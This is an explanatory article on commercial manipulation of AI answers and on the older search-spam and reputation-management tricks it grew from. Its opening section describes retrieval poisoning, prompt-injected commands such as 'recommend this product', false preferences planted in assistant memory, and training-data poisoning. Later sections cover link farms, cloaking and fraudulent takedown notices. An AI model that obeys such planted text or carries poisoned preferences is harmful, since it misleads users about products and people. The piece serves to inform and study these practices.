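# Commercial manipulation of what AI systems say about companies, products and people

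## How an AI system forms a view of a company, product or person

Commercial manipulation of AI answers is the effort by companies, agencies and individuals to change, for gain, what chatbots and AI search tools say about them or their competitors. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing web pages, or the links to them, so that the pages rank higher in search results. The version aimed at AI systems is usually called generative engine optimization (GEO), a term that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. GEO means writing or placing content so that AI systems cite it or name its subject in their answers. Google says this is still just SEO. Much GEO is harmless, some is fraud, and a good deal falls between the two.

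Athenahealth, an American health-software company, is a fairly typical case. The Deccan Herald reported that its marketing chief, Stacy Simpson, started asking chatbots about the company in late 2024. They missed some of its products, left it out when she asked for options, and took details from software websites that were years out of date. Athenahealth then published 250,000 words in six months, written for chatbots to absorb. Simpson says AI systems now cite the company more often, but without a comparison company it is hard to tell how much the new material contributed.

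### From a question to an answer

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines ten AI products that can search the web, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and describes a common sequence. The system interprets a question such as "which liver supplement is best?", rewrites it into search queries, fetches pages, re-ranks them and writes an answer with references. (Black-hat SEO, or search spam, is SEO that breaks a search engine's rules.)

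When a model interprets a question, it also decides whether to search, which users rarely notice. It can answer the liver question from its training alone. When it searches, it rarely uses the user's exact words. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US home internet to models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and logged the searches. ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword-style queries. It kept 43% of the question's words, added the current year to 23% of the queries, and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. For the liver question, the queries might be "best liver supplement 2026", "milk thistle liver evidence" and a well-known brand's name followed by "reviews". Gemini turned each question into about three sub-questions in ordinary language, closer to the original. Both wrote new queries every time. When ChatGPT answered the same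 question twice on the same day, its queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%.

The system then sends these queries to an outside search engine or to its own index. Many systems split pages into passages and retrieve each passage separately. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research environment for testing GEO, does this. It scores each passage on how well its words match the query and on structural information about the page, then ranks the best passages again. A single paragraph that closely matches the query can therefore get a long page retrieved. In the logs of Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question, and 97% of the pages it retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. A supplement maker that ranks at the top of Google therefore cannot assume that ChatGPT will retrieve its pages.

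Re-ranking puts the pool in order, and pages near the top are much more likely to be cited. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked eleventh to twentieth, with about three citations per answer. Position alone explains part of this gap. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in every rotation, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if that source came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

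In the last step, the system writes its answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) builds research versions of these systems and instructs the model to use only the search results it has received and to follow every sentence with a citation. Commercial products are evidently less strict. Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named the brand for 46% of the brand mentions that ChatGPT introduced on its own. Those names most plausibly came from training.

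These numbers come from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) accessed through programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently. The researchers repeated the main analyses on 55 questions about software for architecture and construction firms and found similar results for retrieval.

### Where an outsider can act

Outsiders can most easily influence an AI system through the pages it fetches. A seller controls its own website, can post on sites that take user-generated content, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, and can pay someone else to publish. Planting text for a system to fetch in order to change its answers is called retrieval poisoning. If the text works as a command to the model ("recommend this product"), it is a prompt injection. Outsiders cannot see the system's rewritten queries, but Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who guesses them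 can fill a page with matching phrases.

An assistant's stored memory of its user is a less obvious target for manipulation. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a mode that asks about budget and preferences, reads retail sites and reviews for a few minutes, and produces a buyer's guide. If memory is on, the mode also uses what ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations, so a known interest in gaming can affect which laptops it suggests. An outsider could bias later answers, without planting another page, by getting a false preference into that memory, such as that the user trusts one supplement brand. The outsider would have to do this indirectly, through something the assistant reads on the user's behalf.

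A third way to manipulate what an AI system says is through its training data. Developers train models on large collections of text, much of it from the open web. Planting text in these collections to change what a model learns is called training-data poisoning. It would affect every user of the model, including those whose questions never trigger a search.

### Trained-in knowledge against retrieval

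A model's trained-in knowledge of a company is what it can say without looking anything up. Retrieval means fetching pages when a user asks a question. They differ first in how quickly they change. A new page can affect an answer as soon as the search system finds it, and its influence can fade just as quickly. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, and found that the pattern in one fortnight shared 40% of its variation with the pattern two weeks later but only 14% with the pattern ten weeks later. Trained-in knowledge does not change until the developer trains or updates the model.

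Anyone who can publish a page can try to influence what an AI system retrieves, but only the developer can change the model's weights. Outsiders can try to influence the weights only by putting text where a future training run may collect it.

Errors that an assistant takes from a web page are easier to correct than errors in the model's weights. If an assistant keeps citing an outdated review of a supplement, the maker can ask the site's owner to fix it, and the assistant will pick up the change the next time it fetches the page. Athenahealth removed old material from its website and social media for this reason. Simpson told the Deccan Herald that Google had generally favored newer pages, whereas chatbots would bring up errors from ten years ago. If the error is in the weights, there is no page to fix. The company can publish accurate material and hope that search results override the error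 now, or that the next model learns the correct information.

It is doubtful how far search can override a model's trained-in knowledge, because that knowledge steers the search. Chen and Koudas first asked the models, with search off, which brands they would recommend. When ChatGPT then searched, it wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases if the brand was on its list for that question, and in 11% if it was not. Websites that the model had already named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited at equal rank. These are associations, and famous brands also have more pages and links. Still, a supplement that the model already associates with the liver probably has an advantage before the model reads any page.

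### What a model's "belief" is

A model's belief about a company or product here means what the system reliably says or implies about it across differently worded questions. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Reliability is required because single answers are noisy, as the 15% overlap in cited pages suggests.

Four measurements are common. The simplest is how often answers name the entity. The second is how often they cite it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a specific web address that the platform identifies as support for its response, so a model can name a brand without citing anything. The third is rank, such as the share of answers that put a product in the top three. The fourth is what answers claim about the entity, such as that it is safe, overpriced or under investigation, and measuring this requires someone to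 read and classify the answers.

The remaining one compares two names directly. With access to a model's internal probabilities, a researcher can give it the sentence "The best liver supplement is" and check which of two brands it rates as the more probable continuation. This can reveal a shift too small to change the written answer, although a common word will beat a rare one for reasons unrelated to merit. Without such access, researchers count which brand comes first. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, turns these counts into a score for each brand, such that

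$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Chen and Koudas fitted this model to their collected answers. With a separate score for each brand on each question, it correctly predicted which of two brands ranked higher 74–79% of the time on days not used in the fitting. With one score per brand across all questions, that fell to 64–67%. In a separate test with fixed evidence, rewording a question changed the ranking little more than repeating it did. So the AI models seem to have stable leanings about a brand on a particular topic, rather than a single opinion of a company.

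The researchers' best evidence that a brand name itself affects a model's recommendations comes from a test in which they masked the names. They wrote profiles of equal length for five products per question, added an outside excerpt about each, and showed the models the same facts with the brand names visible or masked. With names visible, the cable company Spectrum's top-three rate with ChatGPT's model was 33 points lower than with names masked, while Google Fiber's was 12 points higher. Even when the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random, one profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another. A better product page therefore cannot fully make up for a bad impression of a brand that a model learned in training.

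### Data voids

A model learns little in training about an obscure company, product or person, and there may be few pages for it to fetch. A data void is a question on which so little independent material exists that a few planted pages can dominate. "Is this brand, launched last month, safe for the liver?" is very likely a data void, because almost everything written about the brand comes from its seller. "Which liver supplement is best?" is not, because thousands of pages address it.

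The small software vendors that Chen and Koudas studied come close to this condition. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named one of them, the odds that its answer named the vendor were about 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were about 4 times higher. Nobody had planted these pages, so the figure measures dependence on thin evidence but doesn't show whether a fake page would work as well. Marketers have noticed the opportunity. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune analyzes chatbot answers for brands, told the Deccan Herald that detailed information matters most to chatbots where little is available. He described a luxury fashion client that went from five pieces of content a month to around 100.

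### Who gains, and how much is at stake

Sellers have the most obvious interest in what AI systems say, since they want their own products recommended and their rivals' products left out. When an answer recommends only three supplements, keeping a competitor off the list can be worth as much to a seller as getting on it. People with a damaging record, such as a fraud conviction or a run of bad reviews, want answers that omit it or make it less prominent than newer material. Agencies sell influence over these answers to all of these groups, and their fees depend on clients believing that it works.

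Being named in a composed answer may be worth more than a place in a list of links, because the AI system has already narrowed the field to a few names and given reasons, work that a shopper with ten links would have to do alone. Sales data are consistent with this. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI tools rose 91% in a year and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often the year before. But people who click through from a chatbot may already have made up their minds, so the gap does not measure how much the answer persuaded them.

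Shoppers are warier than those figures suggest. EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to AI for purchase recommendations without using traditional search* cites a survey by the agency Fractl in which 18% of US consumers had bought something on an AI recommendation without first checking it by search. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026) reported in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* that most people do check, especially for costly or health-related purchases. Broderick (2026) reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* that consumers reject about six in ten of the products AI suggests.

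Estimates of how many people use AI to choose products vary widely with the question asked. The firmest figures are for general use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. In Britain, Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* found in September 2025 that 51% of adults used AI tools to search for products, services and advice. *UK shoppers embrace AI, but trust remains a hurdle* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a summer 2026 survey in which 46% had used AI while shopping online.

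Figures on how many people shop with AI appear to conflict. Search Engine Land published a survey in which 77.6% of consumers had used AI to shop within six months. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) covers a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping. These can both be right, because someone who looked up a single price in six months may have no plans to use AI to buy gifts. Estimates based on conversations differ even more. MediaPost cites 2025 OpenAI research that put purchases of products at 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations. Profound estimates that "commercial" conversations had reached 19.2% in 2026, but it sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers and so benefits from a high number. The two categories are probably not the same, and the lower figure is the safer guide to actual shopping. Even 2.1% represents a lot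 of shopping, since OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find and compare products.

### Optimization, undisclosed promotion, falsehood and advertising

A supplement maker makes accurate information easy for an AI system to read when it lists its ingredients, doses and laboratory results on a plain page, under a title that matches what buyers ask. Carmakers did the same when they put entire owner's manuals online for chatbots. This helps the seller and gives the user a better answer.

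Undisclosed promotion hides who is speaking. A product's maker might pay for a placement, an article that a site publishes for a client, usually without a label. It might also pay for a listicle that ranks its own product above others, or have employees pose as satisfied customers on Reddit. Everything these sources say about the product could be true. A careful reader of the original page might become suspicious because of the tone or the byline, but a user who sees one sentence from it in an AI answer has much less evidence that it is promotion.

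Falsehood is a separate fault from hiding a commercial interest. A company that invents a clinical trial on its own website, under its own name, has disclosed its interest but is still lying. Whether a page is truthful is also separate from whether it follows a search engine's rules. Chen and colleagues distinguish legitimate from black-hat SEO by whether it follows the search engine's guidelines, which forbid tricks such as link farms (networks of low-quality sites that link to one another) and cloaking (showing the search engine one page and visitors another). A truthful page can break those rules, and a page about the invented trial can pass a check for link farms and cloaking.

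In labelled advertising, the seller pays the AI company for a marked space beside the answer. OpenAI has announced such ads for ChatGPT, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described an emerging ad business in February. When OpenAI launched its shopping mode in November 2025, it described the results as organic, meaning that nobody pays for a place in them. Ad labels don't show users who paid for the pages the answer draws on.

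## How search rankings were manipulated, from 1995 to today

Website owners started adapting their pages to search engines in the mid-1990s, when the first engines were cataloging the web. An engine has no direct way to tell whether a page deserves to rank first, so it relies on signals that usually go with good pages, such as the words in the title or the number of other sites that link there. Owners who learn which signals count can fake them, and the engine's developers then have to give more weight to other signals. The old tricks seldom died out, and some from the 1990s still turn up in Google's results.

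In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina sorted the techniques into two groups. Boosting techniques raise a page's rank through its words or the links to it, and hiding techniques keep visitors and search engine staff from noticing the boosting. They defined spam broadly, as any change meant to raise a page's rank without improving the page, whether or not it breaks a search engine's rules, and said that most SEO firms made such changes.

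### Words on the page

Early engines ranked pages largely by their words. A standard measure, TF-IDF, gives a page a high score for a word that is common on the page and rare elsewhere. In its simplest form the score is

$$\frac{\text{times the word occurs on the page}}{\text{all words on the page}} \times \frac{\text{pages in the collection}}{\text{pages that contain the word}}$$

Suppose a 30-word page about a supplement uses "liver" six times, and 4 of the 40 pages in a small collection contain the word. The page's score is 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. If the seller adds "liver" ten more times, the word makes up 16 of 40 words and the score doubles to 4. The seller has little control over how many other pages use the word, so repeating it was the obvious way to raise the score, a practice that became known as keyword stuffing.

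Search engines soon started to discount repeated keywords. In 1997 Ariadne, a web magazine for information professionals, reported that some engines ignored a keyword that appeared more than six or seven times in a row, and that Lycos, an early search engine, was lowering pages with long strings of repeated words. Page authors could get around this by alternating keywords. For example, a hotel site could write "London hotels" three times instead of "London" three times and then "hotels" three times.

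Search engines gave some parts of a page more weight than others, and page authors experimented to find out which. A mailing-list post from the 1990s, *More ways to spam search engines?*, describes a page with 12 title tags, ten of them full of keywords. For the search that its owner suggested, the page came first on AltaVista and fifteenth on WebCrawler. It was missing from Infoseek's results and from HotBot's first page. The page also had keywords in several other places that visitors don't see, so the extra titles may not explain its high ranking on AltaVista. The differences between engines suggest that a trick that worked on one often failed on another.

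Meta tags, which describe a page to search engines in code that visitors don't see, were even easier to abuse. Some site owners filled them with competitors' trademarks so that a search for a competitor would bring up their own page. *Internet Infoglut and Invisible Ink*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that this led to trademark lawsuits. By 2005, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, search engines gave meta tags low priority or ignored them because spammers had abused them heavily.

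Other spammers pasted whole dictionaries into a page so that it matched a huge number of searches. This worked best for rare words, because when only a couple of pages on the web are relevant to a search, even a page with a poor score will appear near the top. Years before chatbots became a concern, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina were in effect describing a data void.

### Hidden text and cloaking

A page that uses the word "liver" sixteen times in forty words looks absurd to a customer, so spammers wrote the extra words in white on a white background. They also hid links in transparent images one pixel wide.

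Cloaking went further by giving the search engine a different page from the one visitors saw. The spammer's server could recognize the engine's crawler, the program that fetches pages for the index, by checking its internet address against a list of known ones or by reading the name it sent with each request. A redirect had much the same effect. The engine indexed a page full of keywords, but anyone who opened it in a browser went straight to another page. Engines could easily spot a redirect in the page's ordinary code, so more careful spammers put it in a script, which crawlers at the time did not run.

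Well-known companies also manipulated search rankings. In February 2006 Google removed the German websites of BMW and Ricoh from its search results for deceptive practices. Both companies apologized and fixed the pages, and Google restored the sites.

### PageRank and the link farm

Anyone can write anything on their own page, but a link from someone else's site usually requires that person's cooperation. Google's founders, Brin and Page, built their search engine around this difference. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* presents their prototype, which had at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them.

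Their formula, PageRank, imagines someone who surfs the web at random. With probability $c$, the damping factor, the surfer follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run. If there are $N$ pages, and page $j$ has $\text{out}(j)$ links, then the score of page $i$ is

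$$p_i = c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

where the sum covers every page that links to $i$. A page passes its own score on through its links, so a link from an important page is worth more. But each page also receives $(1-c)/N$ merely for existing, even if nobody links to it. Someone who owns a thousand worthless pages can collect a thousand of these small amounts and send them all to one place.

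Spammers did exactly that, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to do it. The spammer has one target page and $k$ farm pages. Every farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to every farm page. Let $L$ be the score that the target receives directly through links from outside the farm. Each farm page then has the score

$$p_{\text{farm}} = \frac{c\,p_0}{k} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

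where $p_0$ is the target's score. The target collects $c$ times the score of all $k$ farm pages, plus the outside score and its own share for existing:

$$p_0 = L + ck\,p_{\text{farm}} + \frac{1-c}{N} = L + c^2p_0 + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}$$

Moving $c^2p_0$ to the left and dividing by $1-c^2$ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{L}{1-c^2} + \frac{ck+1}{(1+c)N}$$

With $c = 0.85$ and 1,000 farm pages, the farm contributes $851/(1.85N)$, or about $460/N$, to the target's score. An average page scores $1/N$ if every page on the web has at least one outgoing link. So the target gets about 460 times the average score without any links from outside the farm.

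The farm also multiplies any score the target receives from outside by $1/(1-c^2)$, which is about 3.6. The target passes its score to the farm pages, and 72% of it returns on each round trip, so the total is $1 + 0.72 + 0.72^2 + \dots$. Without the target's links back to the farm, the same thousand pages would lift it to only about 128 times the average.

The farm doesn't create any score, however. With no outside links, its 1,001 pages together have the same score as 1,001 average pages. The target has the score of 460 average pages, which leaves each farm page with about half the average. The spammer therefore needs many pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in their taxonomy that such farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years before, but had become very common as the costs of domain names and hosting fell.

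Spammers could also cooperate. If two of them own 1,000 farm pages each, they can link their two targets to each other instead of back to their own farms. Each target then scores about 851 times the average, up from 460, because the targets no longer pass score to farm pages that nobody needs to find. Cooperation is less attractive when farms differ in size. In an example with ten farms whose targets form a ring, the owner of the largest farm would do better to leave or to charge the others.

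### What the link-farm example leaves out

Search engines combined PageRank with other signals, including how well a page's words matched the query, so a high score did not guarantee a high rank. A score of 460 times the average is also not necessarily high. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy describes an index of about 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista compiled in August 2003. The 86 top-scoring sites held 5% of all PageRank, which works out at about 18,000 times the average for each site. The next 665 sites held another 5%, or about 2,300 times the average each.

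Even so, almost 20% of the sites sampled from that group of 665 were spam. If each site counts as a single page, a farm without outside links would need about 5,000 sites to score that high. It isn't clear from the data how the spammers did this, but they evidently reached scores that very few honest sites had.

The example also leaves out detection. A thousand pages with the same link pattern are easy to recognize, so a sensible spammer makes the farm irregular and accepts a lower score. The spammer also has to pay for the farm pages, which don't count until the search engine finds them. Finally, spammers work hard to raise the outside score, which the model treats as fixed.

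The taxonomy reports several estimates of how common spam was. In samples from two crawls in 2002 and early 2003, researchers judged 6.9% and 8.1% of pages to be spam. In the AltaVista index, the figure was 18% of the sites examined, but that sample took the same number of sites from each PageRank tier, which gave extra weight to sites with high scores. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of the web's content was spam. They noted that people disagree about what counts as spam, so this estimate is rough.

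### Links from other people's sites

Website owners had tools for collecting links before Google existed, because Inktomi, an earlier search engine, could be influenced by links. The same tools worked on PageRank. Under the link-farm formula, a farm multiplies whatever score outside links bring, which is one reason those links were so attractive. Outside links also make the target look less like the center of a farm.

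The easiest method was to post links wherever strangers could write. A spammer would leave a friendly comment under a blog post with a link to a casino. Guest books, message boards and wikis had the same weakness. One response was the nofollow tag, which marks a link that search engines should not count. Some spammers built what Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the spammer's target. Other people linked to the manuals in good faith, and their links helped the target's ranking.

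Buying an expired domain was another way to get real links. When a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, links to the old site remain, sometimes for years. A spammer who buys the name gets whatever ranking benefit those links still provide. Private blog networks often use expired domains this way. In such a network, one owner runs many blogs that look independent and uses them to link to clients' sites. This is a disguised link farm, somewhat less efficient than the thousand-page version but less likely to be noticed by the search engine.

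Companies could also pay for links, and Google announced a campaign against this in 2007. The best-known case came in 2011, when the New York Times exposed paid links to the website of J.C. Penney, an American department-store chain. Google penalized the retailer only after the newspaper contacted it, and the retailer's rankings fell sharply. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *J.C. Penney's Google Time Out Period Lasts 90 Days* (2011), Google lifted the penalty after 90 days, and the company then seemed to rank as well as before.

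The recovery doesn't prove, as the trade site thought it did, that the improper links had played an insignificant part in J.C. Penney's earlier success. The same article pointed out that the scandal had brought the retailer thousands of new links from news sites and blogs, which may have made up for the loss of the old ones. J.C. Penney is also a large chain that people would expect to find in search results. The case is better evidence about enforcement, since Google acted when a newspaper asked questions, and a famous company was back within three months.

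### Trusted hosts and cheap text

By 2004 search engines were mixing many undisclosed factors into their rankings to make fake links less useful. This pushed some manipulators away from links. Content farms, for instance, publish large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people are searching for. They don't need hidden text or a network of fake sites. Each article looks like an ordinary answer to a question, and its only fault is that it was written with little care. Google's 2011 Panda update targeted such low-quality content.

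A page can also benefit from the standing of the site that hosts it. A seller whose own domain is unknown may do better with an article in a section of a magazine's site. Fortune (2024) described "SEO parasites" that exploit legitimate sites, and gave affiliate links as the motive. An affiliate link earns a website a commission when a reader follows it and buys something. A site full of these links can make good money from a high Google ranking, even if nobody there has handled the products. Fortune put the SEO business at $76 billion in 2023.

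Placing pages on trusted sites is harder to classify than link spam. A magazine that tests vacuum cleaners and earns commissions on them is doing nothing wrong. If it rents part of its site to a company that ranks products nobody has tested, readers get much worse advice under the magazine's name, and a search engine cannot easily distinguish those rankings from the magazine's own reviews from the outside.

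Software made text even cheaper to produce. By 2005, spammers were already copying news articles and scattering keywords through them, or stitching together sentences from several sources. The results were often gibberish. Now someone who knows nothing about a product can use a language model to write fluent articles about it, each worded differently. Checks for repeated words or copied passages are much less useful against these articles.

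### Product searches in 2022 and 2023

Complaints that search results were filling up with such material became common, and Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

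For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their text alone. It searched ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular pages. They identified product reviews with a simple keyword test, which was right 79% of the time.

| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classed as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
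| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| English-language pages in ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% |

Much of the large gap between 2.35% and the search engines' figures is to be expected, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir is the fairer comparison, since it answered the same queries, but it returned fewer reviews. After a rough allowance for that, Google's results were only somewhat more commercial than ChatNoir's, while Bing's and DuckDuckGo's were clearly more commercial.

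Across millions of results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average. This doesn't establish that affiliate links help a page to rank. Long lists of products might rank well for other reasons and also have more room for links.

Bevendorff and colleagues inspected by hand the sites that appeared most often in search results, and classed 9% of Google's as spam, compared with 23% of Bing's and 31% of DuckDuckGo's. Several older techniques were still in use. Some spam sites, such as socialmoms.com, were on domains that were quite likely sold or hijacked. Others began as apparently legitimate review sites and later switched to masses of product listings copied from Amazon. Magazines seemed to be the largest group among sites that newly entered the 30 most common. The researchers took this as a hint that attaching a low-quality review section to a respectable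 publication is profitable.

"Is Google Getting Worse?", by Bevendorff and colleagues, found mixed results. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year studied than at the beginning. Its ranking updates often removed spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but remained high. Over the same year, vocabulary became more repetitive on all the search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that AI wrote some of this text, but repetitive wording is not enough to tell whether a language model or a person wrote it.

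### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Spammers still use the old techniques. To build a test set for AI search tools, Chen and colleagues ran 11,800 queries on Google and saved the top 50 results for each. Most of the queries were trending search terms from November 2024 to April 2025, and the rest were words connected with illegal goods and services. The researchers then used automated detectors to look for keyword stuffing, cloaking, malicious redirects, link farms and "semantic confusion", which mixes copied legitimate text with illicit promotion. Spammers did something similar with news articles in 2005.

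The detectors found 1,602 cases in which a query led to such a site, about 0.3% of the results searched, which numbered at most 590,000. This is not an estimate of the share of Google's results that somebody has manipulated. The researchers deliberately included queries that attract spam, which raises the figure, and looked for only five techniques, which lowers it. The detectors would miss a dull affiliate review on a magazine's website, for example. The findings do show that pages using techniques from the 1990s and 2000s can still get into Google's top 50.

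Some of the trade has meanwhile moved to articles written for AI systems. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a network that publishes paid articles on the Chinese content platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts they could analyze and inferred that 466,357 of the accounts' articles were paid placements. They had no access to the network's contracts, so they relied mostly on titles and publishing patterns. When a person checked a sample of 153 Bilibili articles, their judgment matched the study's labels in 89% of cases.

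The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili they have a median of nine followers. Few readers can be relying on the accounts as trusted sources, so any prominence the articles have presumably comes from the platform. This is the old method of placing pages on trusted hosts, used on a larger scale than a few magazine sections allowed.

The network differs more from earlier search spam in what it promotes. Of its placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promote ordinary goods and services. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that at most a fifth was for ordinary businesses, and most of the rest was for gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. Tang and colleagues followed only one commercial network, and might have found one with more illicit products if they had started elsewhere. The format is also changing quickly, with listicles rising from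 16% of placements on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. In a typical listicle, the title is a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and the article lists the client first.

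## How people and companies managed their reputations online

The Bilibili articles compete in a product category, so their clients have to outrank every other maker of liver tablets, whereas reputation management concerns searches for one name. A surgeon or a small company may have only a dozen web pages about them, and a single court report or angry review can determine a stranger's impression. Adding a few pages or deleting one can change that impression. Clients include fraudsters who want to hide their convictions and people badly hurt by an old or false story.

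### Burying a bad result

The simplest way to hide a page is to get other pages to rank above it in search results. Eliminalia, a Spanish company that started in 2013, did this on a large scale. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) draws on nearly 50,000 of its internal files, which were leaked to Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit newsroom, and cover about 1,500 current and former clients. A Mexican union leader paid €110,000 and asked Eliminalia to remove roughly 300 articles, and a mining company accused of tax evasion paid €155,000.

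Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent news sites, identified 622 websites that Eliminalia appears to have used, with names such as London Uncensored and Taiwan Times. The sites carried 3,350 articles that named Eliminalia's clients, usually in a good light, alongside stories copied from real newspapers. In 2019 an Eliminalia employee offered a client articles about an invented person with the client's name and a distinguished career, and expected the articles to reach the top of the search results. Searches for a Spanish police officer accused of torturing a detainee did bring up articles about his poetry first.

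The fake sites also needed links. In July 2022 a guest account posted 7,000 comments within hours on the message board of a student group at a Massachusetts college. It posted more than 2 million links in all. Each link seemed to lead to a trusted site, such as NASA's, but forwarded visitors to one of the fake sites.

It is hard to tell how much these links helped. Google told Forbidden Stories that such links don't guarantee a better ranking. The published screenshots of clients' search results date from January 2022, six months before the comments. The fake articles may have ranked well simply because few other pages mentioned the clients' names.

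### False copyright notices

Burying a page leaves it online for a persistent reader to find. Eliminalia also tried to get pages deleted. In January 2018 Daniel Sánchez, a journalist at the small Mexican news site Página 66, published an investigation of a video surveillance company with a state contract. The founder of the surveillance company's parent later paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to remove 13 articles, including Sánchez's, and three search terms.

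Sánchez first received an email that cited European privacy law and carried the signature of a "Compliance Department" of the European Union. He left the article up. Then a copy appeared on another site, with a false author and an earlier date. Digital Ocean, the American company that hosted Página 66, received a complaint that Sánchez had stolen the text. The company told him to remove his article or lose the whole site, and he took the article down.

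The trick relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Hosts risk a lawsuit if they leave pirated material up after a complaint, but they risk very little by removing an honest article. Sánchez could have filed a counter-notice, but he couldn't afford the court appearance in Arizona that it would have required. According to Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered*, Eliminalia had been copying and backdating articles for this purpose since at least 2017. It also used hundreds of domains to copy real news sites automatically, leaving out the stories that clients disliked.

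Much of what outsiders know about false notices comes from Lumen, a Harvard database of takedown requests shared by Google and other companies. By early 2023 it held over 25 million requests and was receiving more than 7,000 a day. Rueckert reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher on the project, found over 300 articles removed through false copyright claims. These are a tiny share of all requests, but they include only the cases she could identify, and the volume of requests makes careful checking difficult. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* puts the number of web addresses reported to Google for copyright reasons by December 2026 at more than 21 billion.

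After a successful removal, an ordinary reader who looks up the surveillance company cannot tell whether a critical article has disappeared or nobody ever wrote one. Removal can therefore create a data void. An AI system that searches for the company cannot tell the difference either, and it may turn any flattering pages it finds into a confident summary.

### Forged and collusive court orders

Many companies will remove a page from search results or take it offline if a court has found it libelous, even when the order isn't addressed to them. Some people therefore sent in forged orders, hoping nobody would check, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nevada Lawyer Accused of Complicity in Forging a Court Order*. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog, studied such schemes for years and writes in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021) that their number and brazenness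 surprised him. Somebody later tried to get the study removed from Google with a false copyright notice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

The London Times, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, reported that Google had received at least 75 fake court documents. One, a fake UK Supreme Court order, targeted the newspaper's own story about an online pharmacy. The pharmacy's owner denied sending the order.

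In other cases the order was real but the lawsuit was a sham. The plaintiff sued an invented person as the author of a post. The court then received a document in which this "author" admitted that the post was false and agreed to its removal, sometimes with a fake notary's stamp. Nobody objected, so the judge signed the order. Daily Journal's *UCLA professor uncovers nationwide scams involving fake court orders* (2019) lists several variations, such as suing someone who had only commented on a page, or winning by default without looking for the defendant.

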